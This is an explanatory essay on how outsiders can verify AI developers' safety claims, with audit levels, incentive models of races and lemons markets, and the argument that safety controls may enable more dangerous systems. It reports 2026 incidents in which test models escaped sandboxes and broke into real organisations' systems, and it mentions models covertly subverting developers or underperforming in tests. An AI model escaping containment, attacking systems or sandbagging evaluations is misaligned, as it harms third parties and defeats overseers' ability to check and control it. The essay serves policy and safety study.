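# Unverifiable AI Safety Assurances and the Incentives They Create

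## What it takes for a safety assurance to be checkable

Companies that build artificial intelligence make safety claims, for example that they tested a model for dangerous abilities, that filters block harmful requests, or that staff will halt a project if the risks grow too large. The companies hold most of the evidence for these claims, so customers, regulators and competitors have to decide how far to believe them. Since about 2019, researchers have worked on ways to make such claims checkable. They have also argued that claims nobody can check may lead companies to build more powerful and less safe systems.

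One such claim is that a model cannot reach the internet during tests. This matters because developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack simulated computer networks, and a model that gets out may attack real ones. To confirm the claim, someone would have to inspect the test machines' network settings, try every route out, and read the traffic logs while the tests ran. The developer's engineers could do this, as could the firm that supplied the test environment, but a customer who uses the released model cannot. Their finding would hold only until someone changed the settings or a model found a way out that they had missed.

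In 2026 the claim proved false at two leading companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its testing partner, knew that the connection was open. The earliest incidents dated from April. At OpenAI, models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disabled internet access for some tasks but made an exception for Artifactory, an internally hosted service that models could use to install software.

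The network block is a *safety control*, which is anything a developer puts in place to stop a system from causing harm, such as a safeguard, a limit on use, a monitoring system or a rule for halting work. The statement that the block holds is an *assurance*, a claim, with any supporting evidence, that a system or its safety controls are adequate. An assurance is *verifiable* if someone can confirm or refute it without relying on the word of the party making it. Whether a control works is a separate question from whether outsiders can find out. A *developer* here is a company or state body that trains and runs AI systems, and *frontier developers* build the most capable ones.

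### The verifiable claims agenda

The effort to make AI developers' claims verifiable goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, wrote the report with 58 co-authors from companies, universities and research institutes. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. The report defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear. This is looser than the definition above because it doesn't specify who does the checking. It is also much looser than "formal verification" in computer science, which means mathematical proof.

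Much of the approach came from older safety engineering. Nuclear regulators, for instance, may require an assurance case, which consists of a top-level claim, the evidence for it, and an explicit argument connecting the two. The AI equivalent is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use.

The 2020 report sorts its proposals into three groups:

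- Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives and expose their conduct. They include audits by third parties, "red team" exercises in which testers play the attacker, bounties for people who find flaws, and the sharing of incidents between developers.
- Software mechanisms produce evidence about a particular system: audit trails that record how a developer built and ran it, interpretability research into how a model arrives at its outputs, and techniques that protect personal data during training.
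- Hardware mechanisms rest on the fact that chips, unlike code, are physical objects that inspectors can count. The authors propose security features for AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power behind a project, and public money for academic computing so that outsiders can test industry's claims.

Incident sharing has since had a small trial. OpenAI disclosed its models' escape on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three of its own incidents by 24 July. Brundage and colleagues did not expect verification to be enough, though. They note that some important claims cannot be verified, and that somebody must still align developers' incentives with the public interest.

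By November 2026, companies were piloting the agenda. OpenAI had let in assessors from four outside organisations, but on narrower terms than the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised in September, according to researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Four conditions

A checkable claim has to be precise enough that it could turn out to be false. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", one of the sample claims in the 2020 report, rules out almost nothing. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, is to examine four more specific claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer. The claims, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes from the announcement, are that training did not reward subversion, that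 strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One logged attempt would refute the claim about internal use. The claim about tests is weaker than it looks because it depends on what counts as "strong", and a tester who fails to provoke subversion may not have tried hard enough.

Someone independent must also be able to examine the evidence. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what independence requires. Under its conditions, the developer must not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. Payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must keep full editorial control.

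An independent investigation still leaves gaps if the investigators lack enough access, as the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Redwood Research reported that OpenAI had redacted important information and that the investigation's scope did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report. One of those claims concerns a security alert on 27 June, which on-call staff decided was no reason to stop the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face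 breach* (2026). The alert came ten days before the period the investigators were asked to examine, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision.

Evidence that is easy to fake does little to verify a safety assurance, and a developer usually keeps the logs, runs the internal tests and chooses which results to show. For the same reason, financial auditors distinguish error from fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI: a check good enough to catch honest mistakes may miss deliberate concealment entirely. A model may also perform below its real ability when tested, a problem that accountants do not face.

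Lastly, the claim has to concern the system actually in use. The 2026 auditing paper describes "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the developer changes a filter, adds a tool or reroutes some users, and an accurate finding becomes misleading within days or weeks. An auditor can also examine a company's best-behaved product and never see a riskier one. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release. Testing only the finished product could not have caught it, which is the main argument of Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). For the internet claim, this means checking the machines that actually run the tests, and checking again after every change.

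### From bare statement to technical proof

Claims meet these conditions to different degrees, and bare statements meet them least. The line in Anthropic's instructions about having no internet access was a bare statement, and its readers could only choose whether to believe it.

The next step is for developers to publish evidence, such as test results and "system cards", which describe a model's behaviour and risks. Outsiders can then criticise the reasoning, but they cannot see what the developer left out.

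The next rung is outside testing with limited access. Third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. (An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.) AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels in the 2026 auditing paper, belongs on this rung. A small team spends a few weeks to a few months querying the model and reading a limited set of internal documents, at a cost very roughly estimated at $300,000 to $600,000. The team can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it largely takes the company's statements at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. This would do almost nothing to check the internet claim, because querying a model does not reveal how somebody wired the test machines.

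Deep access includes both AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2, auditors spend months reviewing logs and records of decisions, interviewing staff, and repeating a sample of the company's own tests. This exposes sloppiness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, provided the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors work with the company for several years and have authority to examine any system or decision, which should catch most concealment. *Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access, also belong in this category if their access is as wide as the name suggests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI may let assessors examine source code, training data and monitoring systems and talk to staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. An auditor with that kind of access to the test machines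 could have found Anthropic's open connection by trying it.

The highest level, AAL-4, replaces trust in people with technical proof as far as possible. It relies on records that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, and *attestations*, which are signed statements, produced by hardware or cryptography, of which program or model ran on a machine. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult. Even at AAL-4, an attestation could correctly establish that a test machine ran the approved network settings, but the model could still get out if those settings contained an unknown flaw of the kind OpenAI's models exploited.

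### Working and checkable are separate properties

A control can therefore work or fail, and outsiders can or cannot find out which. Each combination gives people different reasons to act.

| | Outsiders can check | Outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Control works | Customers and regulators can reward the developer. Rivals can believe its restraint and match it. | The developer bears the cost and gets no more credit than a rival who only makes the claim. Doubters stay away from a system that is in fact protected. |
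| Control fails | Someone finds the fault. Users hold back, and the developer has a reason to repair it. | Believers rely on a protection that is absent, until an accident or an internal review exposes it. |

An outsider can't tell the two right-hand cells apart. The 2020 report warns that people in this position fall into "blind trust or blind rejection", and so overuse or underuse AI.

The lower left cell is less reassuring than it appears, because finding a fault does not oblige anyone to fix it. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". People can also fail to check a control that is checkable. For example, Anthropic's own engineers could have tested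 the connection in April.

### How an uncheckable assurance could change what companies build

*Adverse selection* occurs when good products leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. Suppose two developers make the same safety claim, but only one has paid for the controls behind it. Buyers who cannot see the difference will not pay extra for it, so the careful developer has higher costs but charges the same price. It must then cut its safety spending or fall behind its competitor. A regulator who sees only the claims cannot reward the careful developer either. Brundage and colleagues consider frontier AI markets prone to adverse selection.

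*Risk compensation* means taking on more risk in the belief that a protection is in place. Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the misuse filters and monitoring that accompany its released models, because it wanted to measure raw ability. The company later wrote that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, so the belief in containment supported the decision to leave other protections off. OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alert may be another example, though staff would also have continued if they had simply misread the alert. In risk compensation, unlike in adverse selection, the people misled can be the builders themselves. It can also happen when the control works. An outside check adds a chance of catching a mistaken belief before much depends on it.

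The remaining route involves competitors. Developers are *racing* when they build at full speed and *pacing* when they hold development to the speed at which safety work advances. A developer might prefer to pace if its rivals did, but if it cannot verify their restraint, it has to consider that they may be racing in secret. The 2020 report describes the same problem in arms control, where states that suspect hidden cheating gain a reason to cheat. The incentive to cheat depends heavily on the *monitoring lag*, the time between a developer's hidden advance and its discovery by others. A longer lag lets a cheating developer gain more before anyone responds.

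Each of these routes is a claim about what people would have built without the assurance, so it is hard to establish. Testing for adverse selection requires a comparison with a market that has the same developers but where safety is visible. Risk compensation requires a comparison with the same engineers without their belief in the control, and racing requires one with the same rivals able to inspect one another. Finding that an assurance was false, even that it had victims, does not show what would have been built without it. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off but was not. Had the company known, it might have fixed the connection and run the same tests rather than trained weaker models. An assurance that nobody believes may also change nothing, or may even slow development by keeping customers away.

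## The argument that safety controls lead to more dangerous systems

A developer that trusts a faulty control may go on to build something more dangerous. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) argues that a control can have this effect even when it works as promised. The argument assumes that AI threatens humanity's existence. The three philosophers present the argument as a puzzle with a conclusion that is hard to accept, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise to give up.

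### The doomed climber

You are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones. According to the argument, you shouldn't give it to her.

They call a case like this a "simple anti-safety situation". It has three conditions:

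- We are sure that a failure of some kind will occur.
- We are sure that things will be worse the higher some quantity is when the first failure occurs. For the climber this quantity is height, and for AI it is the power of the system.
- We are sure that the safety measure will make that quantity higher at the first failure.

If all three hold, withholding the measure has the higher expected utility, meaning the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

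Few people are that sure about AI, so the authors also give a version with weaker premises. It still assumes that failure is certain, but its other two conditions are about what you expect. You expect the world to be worse the more powerful AI is when it first fails, and you expect AI to be more powerful at that point if you provide safety than if you don't. A "common decency" premise adds that you shouldn't do what you expect to make things worse. The authors define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is far more severe than the break-ins of 2026.

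The argument doesn't apply to most safety measures. Sterilising scalpels doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels, and locking doors doesn't lead to more powerful burglars. The authors concede that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to deadlier crashes, but they think the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh that harm.

### Three responses and three obstacles

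The authors expect three kinds of response. The first is *optimism*, the view that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Having fewer disasters would not be enough, since a longer wait means a more powerful system when the next one comes. The second is *mitigation*, which means accepting that failure will come but trying to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The third is *holism*, which means accepting that safety makes the first failure worse but considering the whole course of events. For instance, people might learn from a serious failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe.

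They raise three obstacles to these responses. *Bottlenecking* means that every control depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a power switch, which limits how reliable the control can be. The *Perfection Barrier* means that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. A bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board, while doing damage requires no precision. *Equilibrium Fluctuation* means that even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes be ahead, and a lapse does more harm the later it comes. They raise this third obstacle against the hope that powerful AI will help to make AI safe.

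The same obstacles apply to Mitigation, and the Perfection Barrier is worse there because undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. Mitigation can also spread failures out, making some come earlier and others later. If damage rises steeply the later a failure comes, the late failures add more damage than the early ones avoid. The authors reply to those who hope to learn from failure that the same argument applies to the next climb.

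### Whether failure is certain

The obstacles make it plausible that no control is perfect, but the claim that failure is certain is much stronger. Failure is certain in the long run if the yearly chance of it stays constant, but if that chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing stays below 20%.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a failure this year would do 10 units of damage, the potential damage grows by 10% a year, and the first failure ends the process.

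| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage if the process runs until it fails | Expected damage if the danger ends after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 | 12 |
| 10% | 100 | 9.6 |

Halving the yearly risk makes the expected damage about six times larger in the middle column, as the philosophers would predict. It reduces the expected damage in the right-hand column, because the process may now end without a failure.

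*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop progress, the world bans further research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. Their "moderate optimist" gives each of these an even chance if the ones before it have failed, which leaves a 6.25% chance of destruction. Two of the three also wrote the climber paper, so they evidently don't regard destruction as certain. But someone could expect humanity to survive and still think an accident that kills 10,000 people is nearly inevitable.

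### Whether later failures are worse, and for whom

A more powerful system will probably do more damage when it fails, but some controls also limit that damage. The philosophers imagine handles fixed to the rock that help the climber up and give her something to grab if she falls. With them, she may fall from higher and still be hurt less. The philosophers accept that adding such handles could be a great idea. An AI control that both prevents and contains failures might likewise escape the argument.

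The premise also concerns only the first failure, which may be the wrong thing to minimise. In another of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times larger but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should clearly save it. The authors agree, but they answer that the AI case is less clear because nobody knows that the later disasters will happen regardless, and an early one might lead people to prevent them.

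The climbing story relies on an easily missed assumption that failure stops the activity, as the climber's fall ends her climb. If an AI disaster would not end or slow AI development, preventing it saves lives without causing greater harm later. Safety controls backfire in the way the philosophers fear only if the failures they prevent would have stopped people from building something worse, or if the controls themselves speed up development.

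The argument applies only to controls that let work continue, such as filters, monitoring and training methods. A rule for halting work, if the developer follows it, keeps the system less powerful. One reader who commented on a forum post about the paper objected that pausing is the main safety measure its opponents propose.

### When the developer is wrong about the control

If failure is certain and working safety controls only postpone it, making the controls verifiable doesn't help, just as confirming in a laboratory that chalk improves the climber's grip would not save her. Verification could even make matters worse. The philosophers suggest that AI that seems safe attracts funding and so brings dangerous systems sooner, and investors would presumably trust a confirmed claim more than a bare promise.

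Verification matters much more if developers build systems that could do more harm when they believe they are safer. Suppose that without a control, a developer stops at a system that has a 20% chance of failing and would cause 10 units of harm if it did. The expected harm is 2. The developer then adopts a control that it believes will cut the chance of failure to 1%, so it builds a system whose failure would cause 100 units of harm. It believes the expected harm has fallen to 1. If the true chance of failure is 10%, the expected harm is 10, five times what it was without the control.

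The control does work to some extent, and on the original system it might have halved the expected harm, from 2 to 1. But the developer made the possible damage ten times larger, so the control makes people safer only if it cuts the chance of failure by more than a factor of ten, from 20% to below 2%. A check would have to show that the chance is below 2%, not just that the control reduces risk. From experience alone, it would take 149 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of this, and each trial would last the whole working life of such a system.

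The example assumes that the developer wouldn't have built the larger system anyway. It also leaves out the benefits of that system, which might justify some extra risk.

### How far people offset a protection

Research on cars and floods gives some idea of how strongly people respond to protection. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study in 1975. US regulators had required seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars, and engineers expected far fewer deaths. Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths. Occupants were more likely to survive a crash, but more pedestrians died, which he attributed to drivers taking more risks.

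Later evidence is more favorable to the regulators. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat-belt use across US states and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. So drivers may offset some of the benefit of a protection, but far less than the developer in the example, who offsets more than all of it.

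Levees are a closer match to the climb. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defences encourage people to build on land that floods. A levee stops the small, frequent floods and the town behind it grows, so a flood that overtops the levee destroys more houses. The levee can still reduce average losses. If it makes floods ten times rarer and each flood causes five times the damage, average losses halve, although the worst flood is worse.

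An official assurance can add to the effect. When the US Federal Emergency Management Agency accredits a levee, federal rules generally no longer require homeowners behind it to buy flood insurance. If the agency is wrong, they may have neither a sound levee nor insurance.

None of this evidence measures what AI developers do. A driver who speeds because she trusts her seat belt can still die in a crash, which gives her a reason to hold back. A developer may bear only a small part of the harm its system causes, so it could offset more of a control's safety benefit than drivers do.

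### The dangerous valley

A partial improvement in safety can also backfire when the developer knows exactly how large the risk is. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley" problem. They focus on alignment, defined as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. A badly aligned system is too risky for even a selfish developer to release, and a very well aligned one is mostly safe to release. There is a range in between where releasing the system is worthwhile for the developer but not for society.

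For example, suppose a developer would gain 5 by releasing a system, and a failure would cause 100 in total harm, of which the developer would bear 10. On average, the developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of failure is below 50%. If society's benefit is also 5, society gains only if the chance is below 5%. At 60%, the developer doesn't release the system, and nobody is harmed. If a safety improvement then cuts the chance to 20%, the developer releases it, and society gets a benefit of 5 but an expected harm of 20.

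The developer in this case already has an accurate risk figure, so showing it one would change nothing. The figure has to reach someone who bears more of the harm and can refuse the release. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a system that poses more risk than society accepts. They also recommend outside auditors to address a separate problem, which is that people believe a system is safer than it is. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect that governments and funders can manage its side effects.

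There is some evidence that safety techniques make AI more attractive to build. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Researchers have used the method to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models better at ordinary tasks. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, write that such techniques were arguably crucial to AI's commercial success. Guest and colleagues describe how this could speed up development, since a more useful model earns more money, which the developer can spend on training the next one. They also note that after ChatGPT came out, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" and put much more effort into AI products.

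This doesn't show that safety research caused the boom. Companies already had strong reasons to make their models useful, and might have found a similar method without any interest in safety. Some safety work adds little to a model's general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, show this for anomaly detection, which means flagging unusual inputs or behaviour. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but researchers can improve anomaly detection without making the model much more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers measure how their work affects both safety and general ability, and favour work that improves safety more than general ability.

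### Hunt's argument and the replies to it

In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Hunt expects AI to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, perhaps almost overnight. He argues that such a system would exploit even the smallest hole in its controls. He also argues that researchers can offer only probable safety, so their work enables irresponsible development by letting people believe that somebody will find a solution in time. He wants a worldwide pause on frontier development while people debate the issue.

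Hunt relies on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to Hunt, Yampolskiy argues that making and verifying predictions about AI is almost impossible even now, and that this rules out controlling a much more intelligent system. If so, no one could verify the 2% figure in the example above, and any developer who relied on a control would be guessing.

Hunt's argument cannot easily support a premise this strong, although there are limits on what anyone can prove about a model. An inspector can confirm that a test machine has no network connection without predicting what the model on it will do. This check is weak protection against a system that can find a hole the inspector missed, so the argument depends heavily on Hunt's assumption of a sudden leap in intelligence. With slower progress, developers and inspectors would have time to find faults in less powerful systems.

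Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some solutions are good enough and others are not, depending on how the technology develops. When Hunt asked what would happen if the leap came before strong solutions existed, Leike replied, "You already know the answer to this question." Leike evidently thought safety work did not have to be perfect but might come too late.

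Yampolskiy doesn't think safety research is useless. He told Hunt that it might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought the rise was more likely to be from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

Even on Yampolskiy's figures, the research helps only if it barely affects whether anyone builds the system. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds it, and that an uncontrolled system means disaster. Without the research, the chance of control is 1%, so the chance of disaster is 99% of 80%, or 79.2%. If the research raises the chance of control to 2% but also raises the chance of building to 81%, the risk goes up slightly, to 79.4%. If the research doesn't change the chance of building, it reduces the risk. Safety work with better odds of success could increase the chance of building by more and still reduce the risk.

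Many people expect development to continue anyway. Another reader of the forum post about the climber paper observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues likewise point out that if one party stops, its rivals will carry on, a problem economists study with models of races. A developer that gives up its safety controls in these conditions may simply cause more accidents. But rivals who expect to lose customers or face regulation without better controls might slow down, so the effect may differ between developers.

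### Whether small failures serve as warnings

The remaining argument against safety controls is that they prevent accidents which might have led to a ban. *AI Survival Stories* illustrates this with an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody sees a reason to halt development. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

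The authors do not conclude that people should let every accident happen, because the lives in the city count too. Preventing an accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and it certainly spares the victims. They propose instead that safety advocates prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban. This also gives them some reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing systems beforehand, whereas Guest and colleagues suggest the opposite for the dangerous valley.

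Accidents don't always lead people to abandon or restrict a dangerous technology. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship development, and nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and governments still allow cars and most sources of pollution. According to Cappelen and colleagues, an AI accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if a simple change to the system could not have prevented it. The break-ins by Anthropic's models don't meet the last condition, because the company could blame an open network connection and close it.

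Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that waiting for accidents is ethical or effective. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one may come too late. A dangerous system may also give no warning if it behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer the ethical objection in a reply to critics, saying they support using accidents that happen, but not causing them.

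People also have to learn something from a warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers found the cause and changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this case with AI that behaves in ways nobody predicted.

Incidents can serve as warnings without killing anyone. Guest and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange and hostile behaviour made more people aware of alignment problems without doing much harm. They think Microsoft could have trained much of this behaviour away with existing methods, and that doing so might have made people overconfident about later systems. Near-accidents can also serve as warnings if people outside the company hear about them. A developer that prevents a disaster and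 publishes how close it came spares the victims and still warns others, but if it keeps the incident secret, everyone else is left with the impression that its controls were never in danger of failing.

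## Economic models of markets and races in which safety is hidden

A developer that keeps its near-accidents secret knows more about its product than its customers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, is the classic account of the adverse selection that can follow, with used cars as its main example. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, or lemon, offer a price that suits the average car. That price is too low for people who own good cars, so some of them don't sell. The average car on offer is then worse, so buyers offer less and more good cars leave the market, until in the extreme case nobody trades.

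### Safe and unsafe systems at the same price

An AI developer chooses the quality of what it sells, so it may cut safety instead of leaving the market. Suppose customers would pay 10 for a safe AI system and 6 for an unsafe one, and safety costs the developer 3. If customers could tell the difference, a safe developer would earn 7 and an unsafe one 6, so developers would choose safety.

Now suppose customers cannot tell which systems are safe, and half of them are. Every system sells for 8. A safe developer earns 5, because safety costs 3, and an unsafe one earns 8, so the safe developers stop paying for safety. Customers eventually realize this, and the price falls to 6. Every developer then earns 6, although they could all earn 7 if they sold safe systems and customers believed the systems were safe. A developer that goes back to safety on its own earns only 3, because customers still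 pay 6.

A check can restore safety if it costs less than 1. A developer that builds a safe system and pays c to prove it earns 10 − 3 − c, compared with 6 for an unsafe system. Customers value safety at 4 and providing it costs 3, which leaves 1 to cover the check.

The check must also be hard to fool. If unsafe systems pass a quarter of the time, an unsafe developer that pays for the check earns 7 − c on average, the same as a safe one. A check that misses more than a quarter of unsafe systems therefore doesn't restore safety, however little it costs. This is probably the harder condition for frontier developers to meet. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost such a company little, but it cannot detect intentional concealment.

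Developers also have little reason to buy a check while customers trust unproven claims. When half of the systems are safe, an unsafe developer earns 8 without a check, and a safe developer with a check earns less than 7. If the check costs 0.5, buying it becomes the better choice only once customers think fewer than one in eight unchecked systems are safe.

Akerlof also discussed guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but it is worth little if an accident would bankrupt the seller. A developer with a brand name can lose future sales when its systems fail, but only if customers find out about the failures. A licence helps only if the body that grants it can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

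The analysis so far covers only harm that customers expect to suffer themselves. If an unsafe system would mainly harm strangers, customers might still pay 10 for it, and even a free and perfect check would give developers no reason to spend the 3. Models of AI races deal with this wider harm by assuming that one developer's disaster also hurts its rivals.

### Close races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams or more "enmity", meaning how much a team minds a rival winning. Surprisingly, it also becomes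 more likely when teams know more about capabilities, including their own.

A small case worked from their equations shows why. Two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can adopt only as much safety as its lead, because with any more the other team could win by taking fewer precautions. Teams that know the race is close therefore give up nearly all their safety. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%.

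Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compare races in which capabilities are public, private (each side knows only its own) or unknown to everyone. They find that when capabilities are revealed, rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to compete by cutting safety, but rivals who learn that they are close may race to the bottom. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

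The number of competitors can also matter a great deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that divide their computing power between research and other uses, and is calibrated so that research receives 50% when three laboratories race. That share falls to 11% with two laboratories and rises to the model's upper limit of 95% with four or five. If the reward for being fast disappears but each laboratory still ignores the danger it creates for the others, the research share falls to 0.33% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 12%.

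None of this shows that revealing safety is dangerous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the public information is about ability. The teams also choose their safety levels simultaneously and only once, so no team can see a rival cut corners and respond.

### Pacing and the hidden advance

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), a preprint by two economists at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. This risk, called the *hazard*, either stays constant or grows with the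 distance above the threshold.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at rate α, and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate r.

The paper compares two behaviour profiles. In the *racing* profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the *pacing* profile, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed g, so they never run any risk. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait. A leader just above the threshold may pause, or race a little further before pausing. If safety is too far behind, the leader never waits.

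The hazard determines which pattern can last. The simplest case is a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Profits grow at rate α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but exposes the firms to λ. When λ is smaller than this gain, firms race and cannot sustain permanent pacing. When λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival always races, so unconditional racing cannot last.

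Between these limits, either pattern can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, but only 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and the rival races throughout. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if both paced.

So far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a monitoring lag, in which a firm keeps a new model internal for a time L and rivals learn of it only when it is released. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices. Its rival then races as well but never closes the gap.

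This example applies the paper's formulas to made-up numbers to show how the lag matters. The numbers are not from the paper and are not estimates. Let α = 0.4, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2, with a constant hazard of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster per unit of time.

Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 1/0.15, or 6.67 times the firm's initial profit per unit of time. Secret racing has a value in two parts:

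- Until the rival notices, the cheater's profits grow at α − βg = 0.25. Discounting and the hazard take away 0.3, so the value of each later moment shrinks at a rate of 0.05. Over a lag of L this adds up to 20(1 − e^(−0.05L)).
- Once the rival races too, profits grow at only 0.1, so value shrinks at 0.2. Everything from then on is worth 5e^(−0.05L).

Cheating is worth 20 − 15e^(−0.05L) in total, where L is the lag before the rival notices. That would be 5, less than pacing, if the rival noticed at once, and 20 if it never noticed. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 2.36 units of time, and with any longer lag the agreement to pace breaks down. At that point, the cheater's lead keeps its profits about 42% higher than if the rival had drawn level.

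| Hazard above the threshold | Value of secret racing (pacing is worth 6.67) | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | At least 7.14 | None: firms race even if they see everything |
| 0.1 | 20 − 15e^(−0.05L) | About 2.36 |
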